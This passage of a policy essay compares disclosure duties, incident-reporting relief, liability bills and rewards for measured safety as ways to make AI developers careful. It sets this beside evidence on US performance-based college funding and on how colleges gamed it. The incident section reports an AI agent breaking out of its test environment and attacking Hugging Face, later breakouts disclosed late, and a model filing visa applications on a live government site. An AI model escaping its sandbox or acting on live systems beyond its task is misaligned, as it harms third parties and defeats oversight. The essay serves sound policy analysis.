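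Another problem with the duty to report flaws is that it covers only the flaws a developer knows about, so a developer that looks hard will have more to publish than one that barely looks. The bill's exclusion of recklessness would catch only the worst neglect. Publishing system prompts and known failures also helps attackers plan attacks.

Congress did not pass the bill by 1 December 2025, when it was supposed to take effect. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to introduce it again.

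### Relief for companies that report incidents

The White House took up a related idea in November 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. They disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

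The administration began with threats. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by saying developers must disclose such incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm, and then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

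The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The same week, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

A month later the task force recommended that federal agencies allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising a newsletter from the think tank CSIS). The task force argued that AI had made attacks more dangerous and that existing security standards may be out of date. It also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication, and wanted operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power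 companies, to have more protection from punishment.

Press accounts disagree about who would get this relief. The CSIS summary describes it as relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks, while the French trade site LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes it as relief for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Relief for a bank that an AI agent broke into would do little to change how careful the agent's developer is, whereas relief for the developer could make it less careful. The CSIS reading has better support. According to The Express Tribune, the administration addressed AI developers separately in its own statement, saying that Michael was working on national standards for them to report safety incidents, and mentioned freedom from legal consequences only for infrastructure providers.

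The reasoning would be similar for either group. Suppose an AI agent steals records from a hospital with outdated security. If the hospital reports the theft, its regulator will fine it $2 million. If it stays quiet, it has a 20% chance of being found out, so its expected fine is $400,000. Relief would waive the fine if the hospital reports. The regulator could instead keep the fine and charge more than $10 million for concealment, as the task force did in October. But if the chance of discovery were 2%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $100 million. The case for relief is therefore strongest where incidents are easy to hide.

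The recommendation is weaker than a safe harbor in law. The task force only advises, so the relief would depend on each agency acting on its advice. The relief would also apply only to action by regulators, so the hospital's patients could still sue. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, already protects companies that monitor their networks for threats from some claims under wiretapping and surveillance rules. Industry considers the law essential to sharing information about attacks, but it was due to expire in December 2026.

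Reporting is also useful only if someone investigates. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* uses the Hugging Face attack as an example of how existing rules fall short. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's legal threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents attacked and the developers themselves.

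### Making developers pay for the harm

The second alternative is to offer no reward and make developers bear the full cost of the harm their models cause. They would then have a financial reason to make their models safer, and the government would not need to score anything. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published two model bills along these lines, which are drafts that any state legislature can adopt.

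The bill for catastrophes uses strict liability, which means that a developer has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. American law already applies this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the rule would apply once a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over any 12 months:

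- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

If a model helped a terrorist make a pathogen that killed 150 people, the victims' families would have to show that the model caused the deaths, but not that the developer was careless or that the model was defective. If the pathogen killed 60 people, the families would have to rely on other laws, unless the same model caused at least 40 more deaths within a year.

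Only frontier developers would pay. The bill defines them as developers of general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Ball's objection that such thresholds can miss reasoning models applies here too. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions that other people had modified.

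The institute argues for such a harsh rule partly because victims suing for negligence have to prove what the developer did wrong, but the developer holds the records of its design, training and safety decisions. Under strict liability, victims don't need most of those records.

The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, deals with smaller harms. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle a question that courts have answered inconsistently. The victim would still have to prove that the model was defective.

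| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, or major disruption | None |
| What the victim must prove | The model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who can be liable | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and businesses that deploy the model |
| Contracts that make others cover the developer's liability | Void | Void |

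A court would decide whether a model was defective by considering whether people could realistically have stopped it in time, whether the developer had reasonable security and monitoring, and how well the developer had tested the model before release. The testing would have to be reasonably independent, and the court would ask whether the developer had tested its controls under realistic conditions as well as in the laboratory. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

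The product liability bill conflicts with Ball's plan because, under the bill, following a regulation or voluntary standard "does not by itself defeat liability". A certificate could still help the developer show that it had tested the model properly, much as an audit can under the enacted version of California's SB 813. But the victim could argue that the certified tests were poor, and might win.

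The catastrophe bill is easier to reconcile with rewards. One of Ball's weaker versions removes a certified developer's protection when property damage exceeds a limit such as $500 million. A state could adopt that version for smaller incidents and the institute's strict liability for damage of $1 billion or more. Developers would then have a reason to get certified but would still be liable for a catastrophe.

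### What liability relief does to insurance

Liability also affects safety through insurance. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage that the developer would have to pay for. The expected cost is $100 million a year, so an insurer would charge at least that much. A safeguard that halves the risk would cut the premium by about $50 million. If the safeguard costs $30 million a year, the developer has a good reason to buy it.

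Now suppose a safe harbor blocks 90% of the claims. The premium falls to about $10 million, and the saving from the safeguard falls to $5 million. The developer no longer has a financial reason to buy the safeguard, although the danger to the public is unchanged. It would buy the safeguard only if its certificate required it.

In comments to a group advising California on frontier AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance can encourage companies to measure risks and find ways to reduce them, but only if the companies expect to be liable. Requiring every developer to buy insurance wouldn't solve the problem, because if a developer is not liable for most of the harm, its premium will not reflect that harm.

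Weil and Arnold also think a safe harbor in return for openness or outside verification would be historically unusual. Like Consumer Attorneys of California, they think it is enough that companies can already tell a court they followed good practice. They think better disclosure and testing should make liability work better, for instance by helping businesses decide who should bear which risk. The RISE Act would instead shield developers from liability in return for disclosure, so a court could not use what they disclosed to hold them responsible.

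Weil and Arnold argue that lawsuits offer the same flexibility Ball sees in certification. Companies that expect a risk to be large will spend more to reduce it, and lawmakers don't have to agree beforehand on how large it is. Courts decide who pays after the harm, when people know more.

The usual economic remedy for pollution is a tax on each tonne emitted, but Weil and Arnold say a similar tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk beforehand. They prefer liability because a court can measure the harm afterwards. If they are right, paying developers for measured safety is also impractical, because the government would need the same measurement to set the payment.

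Supporters of liability disagree about how far contracts should be able to shift it. Weil and Arnold would largely let developers and their business customers decide between themselves who pays, except for harm to outsiders, who had no chance to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute would cancel contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's liability, arguing that developers use them to push the cost onto small firms that can't test or fix the model.

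There is a similar argument over cybersecurity. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, opposes a Senate bill that would limit the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, thinks the timing is particularly bad because AI systems are now finding security weaknesses much faster.

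Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model could cause $1 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $100 billion. A safeguard that cuts the annual chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% is worth $5 billion a year to the public, but it saves the developer only $500 million. The Future of Life Institute itself says that a single failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for some of the risk while it still had the money.

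Binding rules avoid this problem because they apply before anyone is hurt. Some, such as requirements to keep records or report breakouts, regulate conduct, which inspectors can check. But a ban on selling any model that scores below 95% on a safety test depends on the score just as a subsidy does. Developers would have more reason to game the test than under most subsidies, because they could lose their whole market by failing.

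### How supporters of rewards can answer

Supporters of rewarding measured safety can point out that, in the economic model, a small reward is better than none. With k = 2, a reward of 0.2 per point leaves society better off, and some positive reward would do so however easy the test was to game. When safety and gaming compete for the engineers' time, a reward of 0.4 raises safety from 0.5 to 0.9. On this view, the American states that tied only a few percent of college funding to results may have been sensible rather than timid.

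In the model, a small reward produces a gain to society of at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 if nobody could game the test, so a scheme that costs more than 0.1 to run is not worth having. Improving the test so that k falls from 2 to 1 raises the best reward from 0.2 to 0.5 and the gain from 0.1 to 0.25. This favours spending money on the test before spending it on the reward.

Some of the proposed rewards would also be hard to keep small. A government can easily offer a small subsidy, but a certificate that defeats most lawsuits could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large developer. Ball's option of a rebuttable presumption is closer to a small reward, because the developer could still lose in court.

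Supporters can also reply that developers can game disclosure. A developer could delete too much, as Kokotajlo worries, bury an important failure in a 400-page document, or report dozens of trivial incidents to qualify for relief. Suppose also that two developers report every incident they know of, but one monitors its agents closely and reports 40 in a year, while the other hardly monitors its agents and reports 2. A customer who compares the numbers will probably pick the more dangerous company, and the careful developer may decide to monitor less.

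Disclosure doesn't do away with scores. The model cards in the RISE Act include performance results, and customers will compare them. A developer that gets no legal benefit from a better result might still train its model on the test to win a contract with a hospital. The RISE Act does avoid adding a government reward to this commercial one.

Supporters of rewards can accept that liability works for ordinary accidents and still doubt that it is enough for catastrophes. A $30 million subsidy would pay for the safeguard in the insurance example even if the developer ignored most of the possible damage because it expected to go bankrupt in a disaster. The government would need to know that the safeguard works, and could perhaps check by inspecting the safeguard itself instead of relying on the model's overall safety score.

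## Whether paying colleges for results improved the results

After states began paying colleges for degrees, the colleges generally awarded about as many as they would have anyway. They did often award more certificates, which students can finish sooner. This response was weaker than the one in the economic model of safety scores, where any reward raises the score.

The most thorough review is *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education*, by Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues (2020). They drew on more than 50 studies published between 1998 and 2020, according to Inside Higher Ed, and relied most on those that could credibly separate the policy's effect from other influences on colleges. They concluded that performance funding generally has "null or modest positive effects" on graduation and retention (students returning the next year).

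Simple comparisons can make performance funding look better or worse than it is. Li notes that states where fewer people have degrees are more likely to adopt it, so comparing adopters with other states can make the policy look worse. If graduation rates are rising everywhere, comparing one state before and after adoption makes the policy look better. Difference-in-differences avoids both problems if the comparison states are well chosen.

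A companion summary by Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Funding for Higher Education*, sorts the studies by outcome. Counting the studies it lists gives this picture:

| Outcome | Studies finding an increase | No effect | A decrease | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degrees or graduation rates | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Associate degrees | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Certificates | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

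The count is only a rough guide, since several studies cover the same states and some are much better than others. The three increases in the top row are also limited. One study found more degrees but no change in graduation or retention rates, which could happen if colleges enrolled more students. Another found gains only several years after adoption, and the third found them only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), in states that paid extra for STEM degrees.

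### Pennsylvania and Indiana

Pennsylvania's state university system began paying its universities partly by results in 2000. Hillman, Tandberg and Gross (2014), in *Performance Funding in Higher Education*, used difference-in-differences to test whether the universities then produced more degrees for their size. They found a modest gain relative to colleges in neighbouring states, but it disappeared when they compared the universities with similar colleges from other states. They concluded that the policy had not systematically increased degrees.

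Both results can come from the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pennsylvania goes from 20 degrees per 100 students to 22. If its neighbours go from 20 to 21, the policy seems to have added one degree per 100 students. If the matched colleges also go from 20 to 22, it seems to have added none. Neighbours share a regional economy, while matched colleges have more similar students and past results. Neither group is clearly the right comparison, so a gain that appears against only one of them is weak evidence.

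Rosinger and colleagues report that Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus (2017) found no increase in bachelor's degrees at Indiana's public universities, although the universities became more selective. Li cites a different report, using data from 2005 to 2011, that found an increase in full-time students completing bachelor's degrees, but no increase among those with Pell Grants, the federal aid for low-income students.

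### Washington's community colleges

The most detailed evidence comes from Washington State, which in 2007 began awarding its community colleges points when students improved their basic skills, earned their first 15 and 30 credits, passed college-level mathematics, or completed a certificate, degree or apprenticeship. Other states treated this as a model because it paid for progress along the way and gave colleges data on where students were getting stuck. The bonuses were less than 1% of the college system's operating budget, though any money a college won was added to its basic funding in later years.

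Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015), in *Evaluating the Impacts of "New" Performance Funding in Higher Education*, followed 31 Washington colleges from 2002 to 2012. They compared them with 175 other colleges in the West, with 18 in neighbouring states, and with 64 from around the country whose earlier results were similar. None of the comparison colleges was in a state with performance funding. These are the estimated average effects, with a dagger marking those the authors report as statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance:

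| Outcome | Against western colleges | Against neighbours | Against similar colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time students returning (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| Full-time students returning (percentage points) | −0.7 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Short certificates per 100 students | +2.4† | +0.2 | +1.5† |
| Long certificates per 100 students | −1.1† | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Associate degrees per 100 students | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

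Short certificates were the only outcome that clearly rose. Washington colleges awarded an average of 7.8 of them per 100 full-time-equivalent students over the whole period, so an extra 1.5 to 2.4 is a large change. Long certificates fell, and the fall was significant against all three comparison groups when measured in proportional terms.

The results most favourable to the policy came later, in 2011 and 2012, when Washington colleges awarded between 1.2 and 2.5 more associate degrees per 100 students than would be expected from the western and similar colleges. A delay makes sense because an associate degree takes at least two years and many students attend part-time. But there was no such gain compared with the neighbouring colleges, and the authors call this limited evidence that the policy was working as intended.

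The researchers also repeated the analysis with false starting dates, such as 2006 and 2008, to check whether they were picking up a trend unrelated to the policy. The false dates did not give the same results. They did find that a large training programme opened by the aircraft maker Boeing might have inflated the certificate numbers. The programme offered 12-week courses at Edmonds Community College, where certificates increased fivefold between 2007 and 2012.

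Hillman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Clive Belfield, which found that Washington's colleges increased their points under the state's own system by 31% between 2007 and 2011, while students' progress through college hardly changed. An official who looked only at the points would have thought the policy had succeeded.

### Ohio and Tennessee, where the stakes were large

Bonuses of less than 1% might be too small to matter, so Ohio and Tennessee, with their far larger stakes, are a better test.

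Nicholas Hillman, Alisa Hicklin Fryar and Valerie Crespín-Trujillo studied results in the two states from 2005 to 2015. According to Inside Higher Ed, they found no increase in bachelor's degrees in either state. Associate degrees were roughly flat, and community colleges in both states awarded significantly fewer of them than community colleges in other states with performance funding. The only gain was a substantial increase in certificates at Tennessee's community colleges.

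Both states were still phasing in their formulas during those years, so the study may have missed later gains. At about the same time, both introduced policies that let high-school students take college courses, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the funding.

Ward and Ost (2021), in *The Effect of Large-scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education*, checked the same two states with an additional method called synthetic control. The researcher blends several other states into one comparison, weighting them so that the blend closely follows the studied state's results before the policy. The comparison for Ohio, for example, might be 50% one state, 30% another and 20% a third. Any gap that opens after the policy starts is the estimated effect. They found no evidence that the programmes improved key academic outcomes.

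Some findings are more favourable. Li mentions a report that more of Tennessee's full-time students finished a bachelor's degree within four years between 2011 and 2013, but that is a very short period. Researchers writing in The Conversation compared both states from 2004 to 2015 with states that had no performance funding. They found that Black, Hispanic and Native American students in some cases earned more certificates and degrees, but the gap between them and white and Asian students widened.

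### Were the stakes too small?

For most colleges, little money depended on results. Slaughter and Ortagus, in *Four Lessons on Using Outcomes-Based Funding to Improve College Completion Rates*, add that funding by enrolment already rewards colleges for keeping their students. Switching to performance funding may therefore change their incentives less than it seems.

Suppose 100 students start a two-year degree and half of them leave after the first year. The state pays $3,000 per student per year, so the college gets 150 × $3,000 = $450,000. If the state wanted to spend the same amount on graduates alone, it would pay $9,000 for each of the 50. Persuading one more student to stay and graduate is worth $3,000 to the college under the first system and $9,000 under the second. Most states mix the two:

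| Stake | What one more graduate is worth to the college |
|---|---|
| 0% | $3,000 |
| 7% | $3,420 |
| 80% | $7,800 |
| 100% | $9,000 |

A stake of 7%, about the middle of the range for states in 2020, adds only $420 to a reward the college already had, so a large effect would be surprising. At 80% the reward is 2.6 times as large, yet the studies of Ohio and Tennessee still found no increase in degrees.

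*A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes* (Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues, 2021) separated states that tied more than 10% of funding to results from those that tied less. It compared colleges in each group with colleges that had no performance funding.

At community colleges, small stakes usually came with fewer associate degrees and often with fewer certificates. Under large stakes, adult students earned more associate degrees, white students earned the same number or slightly more, and the number for Black, Hispanic and Native American students did not change. Large stakes had almost no effect on certificates, except that adults earned more in the first year. At universities, large stakes led to more bachelor's degrees for white students after three to five years, but fewer for Black, Hispanic and Native American students after four or five.

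So the size of the stake does seem to matter. But the estimates for community colleges with small stakes were often negative, which can't be explained by the stakes being too small to have an effect. Perhaps states that chose small stakes differed in some other way that the analysis couldn't control for. The results for universities also give little support for larger stakes, since some students gained while others lost.

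### Could colleges have done better?

Hillman and colleagues suspect that few of Washington's colleges had the money or staff to keep many more students enrolled. Students are more likely to stay if they get good advice, academic support and enough financial aid, all of which cost money. A college has to hire advisers now but isn't rewarded for extra graduates until years later. Adding a short certificate is much cheaper, which fits the pattern of colleges awarding more certificates but not more degrees.

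State budgets made this harder. Li reports that inflation-adjusted state and local funding per student was 11% lower in 2015–16 than ten years earlier. States also tend to adopt high-stakes formulas when unemployment is rising quickly, so colleges may face new targets just as their budgets shrink.

Colleges made some of the changes lawmakers wanted. They hired more advisers, added tutoring, used data to identify students who might drop out, and shortened the remedial courses that many students must pass before starting college-level work. *Four Decades of Performance Funding and Counting* (Li, 2021) reports that Ohio's colleges invested in meeting the new targets. Ohio's degrees still didn't increase, so the investments were either too small or spent on things that don't work very well. Nobody has cleanly tested which, because that would require giving some colleges the formula alone and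 others the same formula with extra money.

Another explanation is that graduation depends largely on things colleges can't control, such as students' earlier schooling, finances and families. This is surely part of the reason, but colleges with similar students get different results, so colleges must have some influence. They may not know how to use it, since faculty and administrators in Washington told researchers that even when their college earned more money, they had little way of knowing whether anything they had done was responsible.

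The researcher Muhammad Azfar Nisar argues that universities also want donations, research grants and higher rankings, and that state funding may not be what they care about most (described in Li's 2021 review). If he is right, community colleges should respond more to state funding incentives, because they have fewer other sources of money and prestige. A 2023 review of 36 articles, by Shin, Shim and colleagues, found more positive results at two-year colleges than at four-year ones. But two-year colleges also award most of the certificates, and that alone might explain the difference.

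### Did states give up too soon?

Many states dropped or rewrote their formulas within a few years, while students who had started under them were still in college. Shin and colleagues found that performance funding generally does not improve completion, but suggested it might have had some positive effects in states that kept it for more than seven consecutive years.

Some evidence supports this. In a national study, David Tandberg and Nicholas Hillman found little or no effect on average, but a small increase in bachelor's degrees when they accounted for how long each policy had lasted. Hillman and colleagues report that the same analysis found a decrease in associate degrees. Washington's gain in associate degrees also took four years to appear.

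Other evidence points the opposite way. Tennessee has paid colleges for results since 1979, and a study of later changes to its original scheme found no systematic effect on retention or graduation. Rutherford and Rabovsky (2014) examined more than 500 four-year institutions from 1993 to 2010 and found that performance funding might even lower performance in the longer term. They were more hopeful about newer policies that tie colleges' basic funding to results instead of offering a bonus.

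Another weakness of the seven-year finding is that a state is more likely to keep a formula if its budget is healthy and its colleges are already improving. Some formulas may therefore have lasted because results were good, and I expect this explains at least some of the apparent benefit of long-lived policies.

Keeping a formula for longer also keeps its flaws in place. Washington revised its system in 2012 so that short certificates earned points only if they led to better-paid jobs or a further credential. Keeping the old rules would have given colleges more certainty, but it would have continued to reward certificates of little value. Nisar recommends adjusting formulas over time, because colleges and their circumstances change.

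### Do the averages hide better designs?

Defenders of performance funding argue that the early schemes were crude and that judging newer ones by them is unfair. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Is Performance Funding in Higher Education Effective?* describes the evidence on the newer formulas as more promising, citing a study that found more associate degrees and certificates, but says they need several more years of research. Rosinger and colleagues point out that many studies record only whether a state had a policy. Such studies treat a 2% bonus for retention and an 80% formula based on degrees as the same, so their averages could hide the effect of a good design.

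Some of the national studies also use older versions of difference-in-differences, which can hide a real effect because they partly compare states that adopt performance funding later with states that already have it. Suppose one state adopts it in 2005 and its graduation rate then rises by one point every year because of it. A second state adopts it in 2010 and gains one point in its first year. Both states gained one point that year, so in a comparison between them the policy appears to have done nothing for the second state.

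This could have hidden real benefits in studies that pooled many states. It is much less of a problem for the studies of Pennsylvania and Washington, because performance funding had a single starting date in each state. The Washington study also compared the state only with states that had no performance funding. Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues also checked their national results using newer methods. The weak results are therefore unlikely to be just a statistical mistake.

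Of the funding designs, paying extra for particular degrees is the most likely to have had an effect that the average results hide. Amy Li found that universities awarded modestly more STEM degrees between 2003 and 2014 in states that offered a STEM bonus. Bonuses for disadvantaged groups had less consistent effects on degrees.

The STEM bonus doesn't seem to have worked as well at community colleges. Sultana (2026) studied it in *More STEM Credentials at What Cost?*, using data from 1997 to 2020 and a newer method that avoids comparing new adopters with earlier ones. The total number of STEM awards did not change on average. In the year-by-year estimates, the number of awards that take one to two years was about 4% higher by the fifth year, while the number of longer awards tended to fall. Sultana sees this as a possible shift towards cheaper programmes, but the estimates are noisy, and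 she calls the results suggestive rather than causal. She also found that colleges did not spend more on teaching or student support after the bonus began, which may be why they didn't produce more STEM graduates.

Slaughter and Ortagus made a more modest case for performance funding in July 2025. They accept that it has had little or no effect alone on the overall number of credentials, but they argue that a formula costs little to run once it is in place, so even a small benefit could justify it. The formula may also persuade lawmakers to spend more on colleges, which could help students even if it had no other effect. They cite recent research suggesting that performance funding increased state funding for community colleges, though not for universities.

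### The new Texas formula

Texas is now the defenders' best example. When the state adopted its new formula in 2023, it also increased community college funding by 23%. Atkins (2026) reports in *Rewiring Community College Finance* that the number of credentials awarded rose 22% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, with increases in 43 of the state's 50 college districts. Credentials in fields where the state expects strong job growth rose 26%. Atkins works for Texas 2036, a policy group that helped lead the campaign for the reform.

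Texas community colleges awarded 125,871 credentials in 2019, 95,216 in 2022 and about 121,700 in 2025. Awards had begun to recover before the new payments started, and in 2025 they were still 3% below the 2019 level. These figures have no comparison group, and the pandemic makes them hard to interpret. To estimate the formula's effect, a researcher would need to know how far similar colleges in other states recovered over the same period.

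Certificates made up about 53% of the growth, which is consistent with the earlier studies. Between 2024 and 2025, certificates increased by 24% and associate degrees by 12%. If a proper comparison group confirms the gain in associate degrees, it would be a better result than any researchers found in Ohio or Tennessee.

The formula also pays colleges when students transfer to a university, and that result got worse. Funding for transfers and for students enrolled at both a college and a university fell from about $332 million in 2024 to $263 million in 2025, a drop of 21%. Atkins suggests transfers take longer to respond, which is reasonable after only two years. Some students who would have transferred may also now be leaving with a certificate, but we can't tell from the statewide totals.

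The research organisation MDRC is studying the formula with the state's higher education agency. According to MDRC's *Texas's Updated Funding Formula for Allocating State Funding to Community Colleges*, the work includes choosing research designs and data for a long-term evaluation of the formula's effects. That evaluation will have to separate those effects from the effects of the 23% funding increase that came with the formula. The state has also already cut some of the bonuses that the evaluation was supposed to test.

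## How colleges gamed the formulas and chose easier students

A college that couldn't get more of its students through a degree had easier ways to earn money under a formula. It could admit students who were more likely to graduate, award shorter credentials, or make its courses and degrees less demanding. There is fairly good evidence that some colleges became more selective and awarded more short certificates. There is much less evidence that they inflated grades, although staff often worried about it.

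### Admitting students who would probably graduate anyway

Suppose a university admits 1,000 students a year. Of these, 600 are well prepared and have an 80% chance of graduating, and 400 are less prepared and have a 40% chance. The university can expect 480 + 160 = 640 graduates, or 64%. If it replaces 200 of the less-prepared students with well-prepared ones, it can expect 720 graduates, or 72%, although no student's chances have improved. The state could even end up with 80 fewer graduates, if the 200 newcomers would otherwise have graduated at the same rate from another public university and the rejected students never go to college.

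The incentive depends on what the state pays for. If the university rejected the 200 students and left their places empty, its graduation rate would rise from 64% to 70%, but its number of graduates would fall from 640 to 560. It would gain funding under a formula based on the graduation rate and lose funding under one that pays for each graduate.

The strongest evidence that universities tightened admissions comes from Indiana, which started paying for results in 2007. *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education* (Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus) uses difference-in-differences to compare the state's public universities with other colleges. *Fewer Poor Students Are Being Enrolled in State Universities* (Kelchen, 2016) reports that Indiana's universities lowered their admission rates by nearly 10% relative to similar colleges. Their students'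 scores on the ACT, an admissions test marked from 1 to 36, rose by nearly a full point. According to Li, both changes appeared whichever comparison group was used, including Indiana's private colleges. That helps to rule out statewide trends, but not other changes that affected only the public universities.

This was a large response, given that Indiana tied only about 6% of state funding to results. Tightening admissions may be so easy that a small reward is enough, or the universities may have wanted to become more selective anyway.

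Lahr, Pheatt and colleagues (2014), in *Unintended Impacts of Performance Funding on Community Colleges and Universities*, interviewed 222 administrators, deans and department chairs at 18 colleges in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee. Of these, 68 mentioned tighter admissions as a side effect of the formulas. The researchers classed 27 of the 68 as describing an effect that had happened or was under way, and 41 as describing one that might happen. Thirteen of the 27 worked at a single Indiana university, so the 27 reports came from far fewer than 27 colleges.

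Only three of the 68 worked in Tennessee. One faculty member there pointed out that raising admission standards conflicts with the state's demand for more graduates. That conflict can't fully explain the low number, because Indiana's formula also gave the most weight to completions.

Which students lost places is less clear. Umbricht and colleagues found fewer minority students entering Indiana's universities in some comparisons, but no fall in the number of students receiving federal grants. Birdsall's *Performance Management in Public Higher Education* also reports a decline in minority enrolment, but Li notes that it disappeared when the comparison group was other Midwestern universities. One person interviewed by Lahr and colleagues believed that an Indiana university had lost a great many African American students after it stopped conditionally admitting weaker applicants. Federal data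 showed that their share of enrolment there had risen slightly, but their number could still have fallen if the university shrank.

### Did access fall across the country?

Denisa Gándara and Amanda Rutherford studied public universities nationwide from 2001 to 2014. According to Li, they found that universities with performance funding admitted a smaller share of applicants, and test scores rose near the bottom of the entering class. The share of first-generation students, whose parents had not been to college, fell. The drop in admission rates came mainly from formulas that set part of a university's basic funding rather than a bonus. Results for Black and Hispanic students varied across comparisons.

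Kelchen and Stedrak reported in The Conversation that colleges with performance funding received about 2% less revenue from Pell Grants, which suggests that they enrolled fewer low-income students. Four-year colleges also gave out more grants of their own, possibly as merit scholarships to attract richer students. The 2% fall appeared at community colleges too, which Li finds puzzling. Community colleges admit almost everyone, so they would struggle to recruit noticeably fewer poor students.

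Several other studies found no general loss of access:

- Kelchen (2018) found no general fall in Black or Hispanic enrolment at four-year colleges, though the more selective ones enrolled fewer Pell recipients.
- Bell and colleagues (2018) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average effect on access of about zero.
- Li and Ortagus (2019) found that Tennessee's community colleges enrolled more low-income students after the state adopted its large formula, but fewer adults, even though the formula paid extra for both groups.

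In *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity*, Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues (2021) used their detailed records of state policies to follow 581 public universities from 1997 to 2019, again separating stakes above 10% from smaller ones. They found no widespread fall in enrolment among minority, low-income, adult or first-generation students, and no change in admission rates. But scores on the SAT, another admissions test, rose by about 15 to 20 points at moderately selective universities with large stakes. Small stakes were associated with some decline in minority and low-income enrolment at the most selective universities and at those that serve many minority students, though not in every version of the analysis.

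The journal version, *The Impact of Performance Funding Policy Design on College Access and Selectivity* (2023), is more cautious. It reports only "suggestive evidence" that minority enrolment falls as more funding is at stake, and it warns of "unconvincing pre-trends". This means the universities may already have been on different paths before the policy began, a serious weakness in a difference-in-differences study. On current evidence, some universities probably became more selective because of the formulas, but nobody has shown that poor and minority students lost access across the country.

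Even a university that became more selective may not have been gaming the formula. An Indiana administrator told Lahr and colleagues that the change suited the university's reputation and "had to happen". A faculty member thought many of the students the university used to admit should have started with remedial work at a community college. Admission rates can also fall because a university becomes more popular. If applications rise from 10,000 to 12,000 and the university still admits 7,000 people, its admission rate drops from 70% to 58%.

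To help tell whether a university improved or just chose different students, a state could use student records to compare graduation rates before and after the formula among students who arrived with the same grades and test scores. In the example above, the two groups' rates stay at 80% and 40%, so the whole increase from 64% to 72% comes from choosing different students. If those rates had also risen, the university would have improved as well.

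The state would also need to track the students the university now rejects. If they start at a community college, transfer and graduate as often as similar students used to, the faculty member is right and tighter admissions did them little harm. Neither test shows why a university raised its admission standards, but if it planned them before it heard about the formula, it was probably not responding to the formula.

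### Certificates that counted as much as degrees

Northside College's switch from degrees to certificates paid best when both earned the same number of points. Li and Kennedy (2018), in *Performance Funding Policy Effects on Community College Outcomes*, report that all but three states' formulas treated them this way. They describe several ways a college could award more certificates:

- start new certificate programmes and recruit students into them
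- steer students who wanted a degree towards a certificate
- add a certificate partway through a degree
- award certificates automatically to students who reach a certain number of credits

Extra certificates affect students very differently. A new student who earns a useful certificate is better off, while someone who gives up a degree for one is probably worse off. A student who gets an automatic certificate on the way to a degree loses nothing, but the state pays for an extra result without any extra education. An administrator in Tennessee, where new certificate programmes multiplied after 2010, told Lahr and colleagues that the awards took a lot of staff time to process and mostly gave students a sense of accomplishment.

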